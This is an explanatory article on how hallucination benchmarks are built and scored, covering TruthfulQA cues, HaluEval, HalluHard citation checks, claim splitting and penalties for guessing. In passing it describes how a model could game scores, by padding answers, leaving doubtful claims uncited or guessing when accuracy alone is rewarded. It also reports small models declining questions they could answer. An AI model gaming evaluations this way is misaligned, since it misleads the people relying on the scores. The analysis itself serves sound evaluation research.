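Removing the extra options did not remove every clue. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, checked the 790 answer pairs in the two-option version for differences in style. They measured six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its length in words, the average length of its words or word parts, and how often it repeats words. A simple statistical classifier then labeled each answer true or false from these measurements, without the question.

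It was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Negation was the most useful cue, because 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%.

Most of the questions concern myths, so "No" is often the natural reply. But a model that rejects any surprising claim would do well without knowing which claims are false. Test-makers could catch this by adding questions about surprising things that are true.

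Namjoo and colleagues chose to remove pairs instead. They gave each pair *i* a score for how strongly it reinforces the cues:

b_i = Σ |β_f| × |Δ_if|

Here Δ_if is the difference between the two answers on cue *f*, and β_f is the classifier's weight for that cue. The sum includes only cues on which the pair leans the same way as the whole dataset. They removed the pair with the highest score, refitted the classifier and repeated this until the classifier was barely better than chance, then put back any pairs that did no harm. The classifier was 52% accurate on the 476 remaining pairs. The ranking of 14 models changed little, with a correlation of 0.915 between the full and reduced sets.

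They also found that models pick up these cues if trained on the pairs. They tested this on 131 new questions whose *false* answers had the usual style of true ones. A version of Llama-3.2-3B trained on the full TruthfulQA set got 27% of these right, far below chance. A version trained on the reduced set got 45%, so it was less misled but hadn't learned to tell truth from falsehood.

The reduced set may still contain cues other than the six the researchers looked for. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose between the two options in TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. It chose correctly on 83% of the pairs it hadn't trained on. Their results on GoldenSwag suggest caution about cleaned datasets in general. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, and its makers selected it to reduce such shortcuts. Yet a trained model scored 93% on it without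 the questions, compared with 87% on the original.

However, the 83% isn't all due to shortcuts, because many TruthfulQA answers make sense without the question. Anyone who reads "If you smash a mirror, you will have seven years of bad luck" can tell that it's false. The 83% therefore reflects both real knowledge and clues from style. The six-cue classifier has no knowledge of the world, so its lower score is better evidence of a flaw.

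According to Bang and colleagues, some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are also wrong, its metrics penalise models excessively, and the test is saturated because it has leaked into training data. Lin and colleagues had initially checked the reference answers by asking two outsiders to try samples of the questions. One outsider disagreed with 7% of the reference answers. Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the other's answers as false, but they suspected that the outsiders had made some of the mistakes.

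More of the reference answers have probably become wrong over time. By TurnTrout's count, 19 of the 256 questions should have specified a date, such as the one about when the most recent pandemic occurred. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 95%, and a model that scores higher has probably given some of the same wrong answers. This problem affects free answers too, since graders use the same reference answers.

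### HaluEval: is this answer hallucinated?

HaluEval, a 2023 benchmark, uses another kind of closed format to test whether models can detect hallucinations. In its question-answering part, a model receives a background passage, a question and a candidate answer, and has to say whether the answer is hallucinated.

The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. To use the Olympics example again, it's as if the correct answer were "Paris" and the hallucinated one "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town". A detector can tell these apart by length without reading either the question or the passage. TurnTrout's analysis includes the best rule based on length alone for each part of HaluEval:

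| Part | GPT-3.5 | Length alone |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62.6% | 93.3% |
| Dialogue | 72.4% | 82.6% |
| Summarisation | 58.5% | 67.4% |

The rule for HaluEval's question-answering part labels any answer longer than 27 characters as hallucinated. It would reject the correct answer "The 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Paris", so it would be useless on ordinary model output. Each question comes with a passage meant for checking whether the answer is faithful to it, but a detector could score high on this part just by learning to prefer short answers.

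Other benchmarks share this flaw. Namjoo and colleagues found that HaluBench copied 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval with the same labels, and their six cues worked almost as well there. The cues also worked on MedHallu, a medical benchmark that pairs a conclusion from a research paper with a false answer written by a model. Length explained only part of that result. When people write the correct answers and a model writes the false ones, the answers are likely to differ in several aspects of style that a detector can learn. One remedy is to have the same model write both, with the same instructions about length.

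Another weakness of yes-or-no tasks is that models tend to agree with what they read. In *C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), most models were more likely to accept a false statement than to reject a true one. A yes-or-no score therefore partly measures this tendency. Reporting the two kinds of error separately shows it, as long as the test contains enough true and false statements.

### Direct comparisons of the formats

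C-FAITH, a Chinese benchmark that language-model agents built from 1,399 encyclopedia articles, also compares formats directly. For each question, the agents wrote a correct answer and three hallucinated ones, which Zhang and colleagues turned into free-answer, four-option and true-or-false tasks. The table gives the published hallucination rates (the share of wrong answers) for five of the 16 models. The last two columns apply the correction for chance, which multiplies the rate by 4/3 for four options and by 2 for true or false.

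| Model | Free answer | Four options | True or false | Four options, corrected | True or false, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.2% | 10.4% | 14.3% | 13.9% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3% | 11.6% | 16.7% | 15.5% | 33.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 32.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 19.2% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4 | 43.4% | 22.6% | 22.9% | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 56.7% | 19.3% | 28.3% | 25.7% | 56.5% |

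All five models look much better when they don't have to write the answer. Guessing is enough to explain this for the true-or-false task, since the corrected rates are about the same as the free-answer rates or higher, but it doesn't explain the low rates with four options. Models may have ruled out some options or used clues in the wording. The questions may also have been easier, because Zhang and colleagues removed those whose hallucinated options were too similar, which makes the comparison less exact.

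The format also changes which model looks better. Llama-3.1-70B made fewer mistakes than GPT-4 when choosing from four options, but its hallucination rate was 13 points higher than GPT-4's when answering freely. Someone who used the four-option results to choose a model for writing answers to users would pick the wrong one.

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, avoided the problem of unequal questions by asking the same ones in both formats. They wrote 150 questions, in six languages, about BBC reports from a single day in April 2026 and gave them to six models. One model, Gemini 3 Pro, answered only 100, which left 850 pairs of answers. The models could search the web, so this wasn't a closed-book test. Three judge models compared the free answers with the reference answers.

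Accuracy was 86.9% with five options and between 70.2% and 71.1% with free answers, depending on the judge. The gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, the weakest model. Correcting for chance lowers the multiple-choice figure only to 83.6%, so random guessing accounts for about 3 points of the average gap of about 16.

Another finding from the same study may explain part of the remaining gap between formats. Suzgun and colleagues found that errors in their main multiple-choice test often came from models relying on a source about the right topic that gave different details. For example, a Hindi BBC article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English sources gave 10–12%. A model that had found only the English figure would give it as a free answer and be marked wrong. If the options included 7% but nothing near 10–12%, the mismatch would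 prompt it to search again. The free answer isn't made up, though, so the gap probably includes some answers that a reasonable reader would accept.

Despite the gap, the six models ranked in the same order in both formats with all three judges. Chandak and colleagues got a different result when they compared 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, two difficult exam-style benchmarks. When models had to write their own answers, Gemma-3 27B fell considerably in the MMLU-Pro ranking, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among those that rose. The two results are compatible because the chatbots in the news study differed widely in accuracy, from 69% to 96% over its main two-week test, so a change of format was less likely to reorder them. In a larger group with many similar scores, a difference of a few points can change the order.

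Two formats can give the same average score but different results on individual questions. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. GLM4-9B, a small model, answered only 12% of its test questions correctly in all four formats. Some of this inconsistency comes from the rewriting, since human reviewers found that about 8% of sampled rewrites did not preserve the answer.

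The same researchers then trained models on the multiple-choice versions of the questions, which mainly improved multiple-choice scores and had little effect on how many questions a model could answer in every format. Training on all four formats raised the share GLM4-9B could answer in every format from 12% to 20%. A higher multiple-choice score after training therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model will write fewer false answers.

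### Answer matching and the costs of free answers

The main objection to free answers has been that someone has to grade them. Chandak and colleagues argue that recent models have largely solved this problem for questions with one right answer. In their method, *answer matching*, the tested model sees only the question. A second model then decides whether the response means the same thing as the reference answer. The second model doesn't need to know the subject, so its task is much easier than judging an answer from its own knowledge.

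They tested this on hard maths problems, where a program can check free answers exactly. The table shows how closely several methods agreed with the program about which questions Qwen2.5-7B could answer. Agreement is measured with Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching by Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
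| Judging by DeepSeek-V3 without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Showing the model each option separately and asking if it is correct | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Picking the option with the highest probability | 0.07 |

In 85% of the cases where ordinary multiple choice was wrong, it credited Qwen2.5-7B with solving a problem that the model couldn't solve unaided. Showing each option separately gave an overall score of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but its low agreement means it often gave the model credit for the wrong questions. Picking the most probable option, as in the original MC1, did worst. That method gives a model no chance to work through a problem before answering, which matters more in maths than for a question about mirrors.

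On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent models that graded free answers by matching them to reference answers agreed with human graders about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. In the news study, too, the three judges were unanimous on 94.7% of the answers. Older graders were less reliable. The GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues trained to grade TruthfulQA agreed with human verdicts 90% to 96% of the time, and it needed thousands of labelled examples.

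A small rate of grading error shrinks the measured gap between models less than guessing does. Suppose one model knows 40% of the answers and another knows 50%. On questions with four options, if both guess at random when they don't know, they score 55% and 62.5%, so the 10-point gap shrinks to 7.5. With free answers and a grader that misjudges 5% of both right and wrong answers, they score 41% and 50%, a gap of 9 points. But guessing affects all models in much the same way, whereas a grader may favour one model's style. Chandak and colleagues found no sign that their graders favoured their own answers, though they didn't test whether a model could fool a grader with vague replies or by listing several answers.

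Grading doesn't necessarily make free answers more expensive to evaluate. Across the 17 models, answer matching cost no more than multiple choice and sometimes less, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. Calculating the probability of each option, as in the original MC1, costs even less because the model doesn't write anything.

Free answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. Lin and colleagues prevented this by making each model always choose the most probable next word, which makes results easier to reproduce but shows only one of the answers a user might get. Asking each question several times shows the variation, but each repetition adds more answers to generate and grade.

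A harder problem to fix is that many questions don't work without their options. "Which of these animals is a mammal?" has one right answer in a list of four animals, but thousands without the list. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions in their sample because they were too vague or had several right answers, and the rest were more often about science and maths. Test-makers who want free answers are better off writing questions for that purpose, as the makers of SimpleQA did.

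Making the options harder is not an easy alternative. MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of the four in its predecessor, MMLU, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. This reduced the score from guessing from 25% to 10%. But a model that Chandak and colleagues trained to answer without the questions still got 41% on MMLU-Pro, slightly more than the 39% it got on MMLU, so the new options had evidently introduced new clues. Models don't necessarily use those clues normally, since the same model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the special training.

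### Choosing a format for faithfulness

Most of these comparisons concern factuality, but options can be more useful in a grounded test, because test-makers can write each wrong option to reveal a particular failure. A question about the passage that gives Einstein's birthplace as Paris could offer Paris, Ulm, Munich and "The passage doesn't say". A model that picks Ulm has probably relied on memory, while one that picks Munich has made some other mistake or guessed. However, "The passage doesn't say" also hints that information may be missing, which a user's question wouldn't do.

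Free-answer tests can show what a model adds to a source, which multiple-choice tests can't. Given a passage that says Einstein was born in Paris, a model might write that he was born in Paris, "where his father ran a shop". The birthplace is faithful to the passage, but the shop is made up. Additions like this are the main concern in summarisation.

The best format therefore depends on the purpose of the test:

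| Purpose | For factuality | For faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, frequent checks during development | Four or more options, with a correction for chance | Questions on a passage, with options for the passage's answer, the remembered answer and "not stated" |
| Testing resistance to a false belief | A free answer, or two options matched in length and style | A free answer to a question about an altered passage |
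| Estimating how often users will see hallucinations | Free answers, matched against a reference answer | Free answers and summaries, checked against the source |
| Testing a detector | True and false answers by the same writer, matched in length | Supported and unsupported answers by the same writer, matched in length |
| Finding out whether a model knows something it fails to produce | The same question with and without options | The same question on the same passage, with and without options |

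## How are long answers broken down and checked?

A long answer often mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show how much of it is false. FACTS Grounding, for example, fails an answer whether one of its forty claims is unsupported or all forty are. To tell such answers apart, test-makers split each answer into claims, or single checkable statements, and score each one separately.

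LongWiki, the long-answer task in HalluLens, follows the usual procedure. Bang and colleagues illustrate the first step with a sentence about the flag of the Japanese Empress. In that sentence, the flag has a chrysanthemum design similar to another flag's, but is smaller, square and on a white background.

1. A language model rewrites the answer as short claims that make sense on their own. The flag sentence becomes three: the Empress of Japan's flag features a chrysanthemum design, it has a white background, and it is square. Each claim names the flag, since nobody could check "it is square" alone.
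2. The model leaves out anything that evidence can't settle. If the answer added that the flag is elegant, that opinion would not become a claim.
3. A search step looks for evidence about each claim.
4. A judge model reads each claim with its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
5. The testers combine the verdicts into a score for the answer, then average over all answers.

In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which scores a long text by the share of its individual facts that have support. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) followed in 2024 as part of the LongFact benchmark and uses evidence from Google. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE as having a model write a search query for a claim, read the results, use them to write the next query, and decide after five rounds whether the results support the claim. VeriScore (Song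 and colleagues, 2024) focuses on extracting only claims that someone could verify. Without this filter, a judge might mark advice and opinions as unsupported, making a helpful answer look full of hallucinations. LongWiki uses VeriScore's prompts to extract and judge claims, and takes one of its metrics from SAFE.

### Why precision alone rewards short answers

Suppose an answer contains N claims and the evidence supports S of them. The three usual metrics are

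precision = S / N

recall at K = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that have support. Recall would ideally be the share of all relevant facts that the answer includes. Nobody can list every relevant fact, so testers choose a number K of supported claims that they expect from a full answer and measure recall against K. F1 at K is high only if both precision and recall are high.

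One LongWiki prompt asks for the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. Imagine that one model replies with two careful sentences and another with a page:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 4 | 40 |
| Supported claims | 4 | 30 |
| Precision | 100% | 75% |
| Recall at 32 | 12.5% | 93.8% |
| F1 at 32 | 22.2% | 83.3% |

The short answer scores much higher on precision, but a model could get 100% precision on every question by stating only one obvious fact. F1 at 32 favours the long answer despite its ten unsupported claims. With K set to 5, the short answer would win by 89% to 86%, but from K = 6 upwards the long answer wins. Choosing K therefore means deciding how much a good answer should contain, and a value that suits an encyclopedia entry will give a low score to a sensible reply to a simple question.

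F1 at K can also reward padding. For an answer with no more than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to

F1 at K = 2S / (N + K)

Adding a claim raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported exceeds S/(N + K), which is half the current F1. For the short answer above, the threshold is 4/36, or 11%. Training a model to maximise F1 at 32 would therefore teach it to add claims even when they are probably false. Precision alone can discourage a model from including claims that are probably true, so readers need to see both scores.

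In Bang and colleagues' LongWiki results, with K set to 32, the ranking of the 13 models depends on the metric. Claude 3 Haiku had the second-highest precision, 65.2%, but the second-lowest recall, and came fifth on F1. Llama 3.3 70B had a higher F1 score than Claude 3 Haiku, although its precision was only 52.4%. GPT-4o came first on every measure, but its precision was 71.0%, so nearly three in ten of its claims lacked support in Wikipedia. The models date from 2024.

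### The evidence decides what the score measures

Bang and colleagues built LongWiki's 250 prompts from Wikipedia pages, much as they built the short questions of PreciseWikiQA, but kept only prompts that needed an answer of at least a paragraph. They left out the more obscure half of the pages because models would have declined too many of those prompts, leaving few long answers to check.

To find evidence, Bang and colleagues' software collects the Wikipedia page the prompt is based on and other Wikipedia pages whose titles contain names from the prompt. It divides these pages into passages of 256 tokens and gives the judge the five most similar to the claim. They left out web search because it would check answers against the latest facts rather than the training data.

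If a model says Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics, a SAFE-style check on the web should reject the claim, while a check against a copy of Wikipedia from the same time as the model's training data would accept it. SAFE therefore measures factuality against the web, while LongWiki tries to distinguish invented claims from outdated ones.

Wikipedia is a less convincing stand-in for training data when checking long answers than when checking short ones. A short question written from a Wikipedia page usually asks for a fact on that page. Fan and colleagues point out that in a long answer, the model may add information from other parts of its training data, and that a claim can disagree with a Wikipedia article while agreeing with the training data. If a model mentions a damaged bridge described in a newspaper article it was trained on, LongWiki will probably count the statement as a hallucination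 even though the training data supports it.

Fan and colleagues respond to this by asking the model for its sources. Their benchmark, HalluHard, requires models to cite a source for each factual claim and then checks the claim against the cited work, which gives a third kind of evidence:

| Test | Evidence | What an unsupported claim may mean |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Google search results | The claim is false, or the search missed the evidence |
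| LongWiki | Wikipedia passages | The model invented it, or learned it from another source |
| HalluHard | The work that the model cites | The model invented the claim or the citation, or attached a true claim to the wrong work |

### HalluHard: citations in conversation

Fan and colleagues wanted a harder test because models were already getting close to perfect scores on the older ones. They note that models in the GPT-5 family had a hallucination rate of only around 1% on LongFact, even without web search.

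HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from an earlier study of legal research tools, and a language model wrote another 50 based on past California bar exams. The research questions come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have more than 1,000 citations and the other half have between 5 and 30, so models have probably seen a lot about the first group and little about the second. The medical questions draw on official guidelines that were public before 2023. The programming questions cover Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

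Each question starts a three-turn conversation. After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question. In an example from HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, the user first asks what it means for a language model to hallucinate, then asks for a straightforward benchmark. The model recommends SimpleQA, cites the paper by Wei and colleagues, and adds that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper is real and correctly cited, but Wei and colleagues required answers that don't change over time, so the claim is a hallucination.

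The judge checks for a *reference failure*, in which the cited work doesn't exist or the citation gets its details wrong, and a *content failure*, in which the work doesn't support the claim. Either one makes the claim a hallucination. To find evidence, a model searches the web for up to five rounds, stopping early if it has enough. In each round it can open about two web pages and one PDF. Software then cuts the text down to the most relevant 1,500 words or so, and the judge gives a verdict on each kind of failure. If the judge can't decide, a model with its own web search takes over.

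Using an automatic judge takes far less effort than human checking. Two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims from ten answers, and the judge's verdicts on content matched theirs 88% of the time.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and checked up to five randomly chosen claims per answer. That gives at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. They used all 200 programming questions but judged each answer as a whole, looking for packages, functions or arguments that don't exist. The table shows the hallucination rates of some of the models:

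| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

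The separate columns for each field are more informative than the averages, which combine two different units. A single invented function fails an entire programming answer, while a bad claim in the other fields counts as only one claim. Web search helped both models greatly in research and medicine, but the rates for GPT-5.2 in law and Claude Opus 4.5 in programming rose slightly, by amounts that chance could explain.

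A rate of 84% can also include true claims. If a model correctly describes a statistical method but cites a paper that never mentions it, the claim fails. This standard is reasonable for a lawyer or researcher who needs to rely on the citation, but the resulting score isn't comparable with one from SAFE, which would accept the claim if any search result supported it.

### Real citations that don't support the claim

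Search reduced reference failures proportionally more than content failures. On the research questions, it cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures by more than four fifths, from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures by about two thirds, from 83.9% to 29.5%.

The two rates overlap, because a work that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims whose citation is correct but whose content isn't in the cited work:

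| Research questions | Reference failure | Content failure | Correct reference, unsupported content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

Search removed most of GPT-5.2's bad references but barely changed the last column. About half of the claims with a correct reference still had no support in the cited work. These errors are harder for a user to notice than invented papers, because looking up the title turns up a real paper.

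Fan and colleagues suggest that access to documents explains much of this. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from the links they found, although the judge could. Claude also cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read in full. Encyclopedic sources might be enough for a user who wants an overview, but someone writing a literature review needs the papers.

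Search also changes what HalluHard measures. Without search, a model must recall both a paper and its contents, so the task is closed-book. With search, the model can read a source before writing about it, so a content failure is closer to a faithfulness failure, although the model chose the source itself.

In law, research and medicine, hallucinations generally became more common as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, and found that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. But the follow-up questions may also be harder, because a user who has received an overview tends to ask for details. The rate fell in programming, where conversations narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. Testers could separate the two explanations by correcting the mistakes in the first two answers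 and asking the same third question again.

The follow-ups also differ between models, because the simulated user writes them in response to each model's answers. Only the opening questions are the same for every model. A model that gives a detailed first answer may get harder follow-ups than one that gives a vague answer.

More thinking helped some models but not others. In law, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without thinking to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three settings tested. It wrote more at the higher settings, which gave it more opportunities for mistakes.

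Checking a fixed number of claims per answer stops long answers from dominating the total, but models can still benefit from brevity, contrary to what Fan and colleagues argue. The score estimates precision and does not reflect how much a model says, so a model that made one safe, well-cited claim per answer would get a hallucination rate near zero. The extractor also keeps only claims that come with a reference, so a model could protect its score by leaving its doubtful statements uncited.

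### What splitting and retrieval get wrong

The example of the Empress's flag shows how splitting a sentence into claims can lose information. The original sentence describes the design as smaller than on the other flag, but none of the three claims mentions size. If the size were the only mistake in the sentence, the answer would get full marks.

Splitting an answer into claims can also hide an error in how two facts are connected. "Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity" is false, because he won it chiefly for explaining the photoelectric effect. But a careless split might produce two true claims, that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize and that he developed the theory of relativity. Splitting can also make a correct claim look wrong by dropping a qualification. If an answer says that according to the document the Olympics took place on Mars, and the split drops "according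 to the document", the judge will reject a faithful report as a false statement about the world.

Fan and colleagues encountered a similar problem with code, so they judge programming answers whole. A program can call a function that it defined a few lines earlier, but a judge that sees only the call will search the web for the function, find nothing and label it a hallucination.

Even when the claims accurately reflect the answer, their number affects the score. "Einstein was born in Ulm, Germany, in 1880" gets only the year wrong. Its precision is 0% if it is treated as one claim and 67% if it is split into three (the city, the country and the year). Two testers who use different splitters can therefore get different scores from identical answers, and K = 32 represents a different amount of information for each. Comparing models is fair only if the same splitter, with the same prompt, processed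 all their answers.

Retrieval errors mostly make models look worse, because a claim counts as unsupported when the search misses the evidence. SAFE checks claims against only the short extracts that a search engine displays. Fan and colleagues point out that the evidence may be in a table, a footnote or a later section of the page, and that an ambiguous extract can also make a false claim look true. Their own judge draws on full texts, but it uses only about 1,500 words selected by software, which may leave out the one sentence that matters in a long paper. LongWiki searches for pages using names in the prompt, not names that first appear in the answer. If an answer about Cyclone Bejisa mentions a minister's visit that only the minister's page records, the search will probably miss that page.

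Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true, but the search finds evidence for only 85% of the true ones. If the judge makes no other mistakes, measured precision will be 76.5%, and more than half of the apparent hallucinations will be true statements. The search probably fails more often on obscure subjects because fewer pages cover them, so the test itself may cause part of any measured rise in hallucination on those subjects. Testers can estimate this error by giving the checking system claims known to be true, on both famous and obscure subjects, and counting how many it rejects.

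## How should a test score a refusal or a guess?

A model that doesn't know the answer to a question can guess or decline. A guess has some chance of being right and a refusal has none, so a test that counts only right answers favours models that guess.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. On a test with 1,000 questions about birthdays that no model has learned, a model that declines them all would score 0, while one that picks dates at random would get about 3 right and 997 wrong, and rank higher.

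If *p* is the probability that a model's answer is right, guessing earns an average of *p* points and declining earns 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero.

Real results show the same problem. A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. One of them, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. The other, GPT-5-mini, declined far more often and made many fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

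Kalai and colleagues also surveyed ten popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the programming test SWE-bench. Nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception is WildBench, where a judge model grades answers from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score lower than a "fair" answer containing hallucinations.

Most of these benchmarks test reasoning, maths or programming rather than hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that specialised hallucination tests haven't solved the problem because developers select models and training methods using the mainstream scores, which favour guessing. The survey shows that this incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. Measuring that would require comparing models developed under different scoring rules.

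### The threshold rule

Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring of existing benchmarks and stating the new rule in the prompt. The tester picks a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. The table shows what a model that is 60% likely to be right can expect:

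| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Decline |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | Decline |

The 2025 paper gives the cost at 0.75 as 2, but this is a misprint.

Other versions of the rule use different point scales. The 2026 paper gives *t* points for a refusal and none for an error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* points for a right answer and deducts *t* for a wrong one, so at a threshold of 0.85 a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. The best choice is the same under all three versions, but their scores aren't directly comparable.

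Testers can also apply a penalty without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that retrieve documents before answering, deducts four points for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%. The systems see only the questions and a standard prompt, so the score reflects how cautious they are by default. This score is useful to a buyer, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a threshold. But with a hidden penalty, a model can lose points because its developer assumed a different threshold. Stating the threshold avoids this and lets testers check whether the model declines more often as the penalty rises.

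### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA at several thresholds. All four models declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 each would have scored higher by declining every question.

They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. Without a stated scoring rule, this method lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, it raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. The other three models showed the same pattern.

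Smaller models respond much less to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, they declined to answer 5.5 percentage points less often, the opposite of what the rule requires.

Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, this raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91%. But with the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The models were mostly responding to the extra line rather than the threshold, which a test at 0.75 alone would not have shown.

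The models could still have been following the rule if they rated nearly all their answers less than 50% likely to be right. To test this, Moon asked each model whether its own answers were correct and used the known answers to convert its replies into realistic probabilities. A program that accepted answers with a probability above 50% kept 46% of them, and 71% of those were right. At the same threshold, the models had answered only 7% of the questions. Their replies evidently contained useful information about which answers were right, but the models declined anyway. The conversion was less reliable when Moon based it on one set of questions and applied it to another, and in one case the program then did worse than declining everything.

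A scoring rule gives a model an incentive to decline but, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes, doesn't ensure that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right. Testers can estimate the threshold a model actually uses, as *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) does, by finding the confidence level at which the model is equally likely to answer or decline. If the prompt sets a threshold of 75% and the model's own threshold is 40%, the model is guessing too often.

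### Three different hallucination rates

Even without penalties, refusals affect how we interpret a hallucination rate. Researchers use at least three versions of this rate, which divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. The table shows them, calculated from Bang and colleagues' PreciseWikiQA results.

For example, Llama-3.1-405B declined 56.77% of the questions and attempted the other 43.23%. It got 26.84% of its attempts wrong, which is 11.6% of all the questions. The model dates from 2024, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic but aren't a guide to current performance.

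| | Llama-3.1-405B | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 31.6% | 52.6% | 8.7% |
| Declined | 56.8% | 4.1% | 83.1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 11.6% | 43.3% | 8.2% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted (HalluLens) | 26.8% | 45.2% | 48.4% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly (AA-Omniscience) | 17.0% | 91.3% | 9.0% |

GPT-4o's hallucination rate is 43%, 45% or 91%, depending on the definition. Llama-3.1-8B has the lowest rate of the three models under two definitions and the highest under the third. It rarely answered, so it gave few false answers, but nearly half of the answers it gave were wrong.

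The rate over all questions shows how often a user would get a false answer. The rate over attempted questions shows how far to trust an answer the model gives. AA-Omniscience's rate shows what a model does when it can't answer correctly. GPT-4o's 91% means that when it failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 91% of the time instead of declining. It doesn't mean that 91% of its answers were false.

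The blog Live in the Future makes this mistake with GPT-5.5, which had 57% accuracy and an 86% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The blog divides 86 by 57 and reports about 1.5 wrong answers for every right one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 didn't get right. The model answered about 37% of all questions incorrectly, which is about 0.65 wrong answers for every right one.

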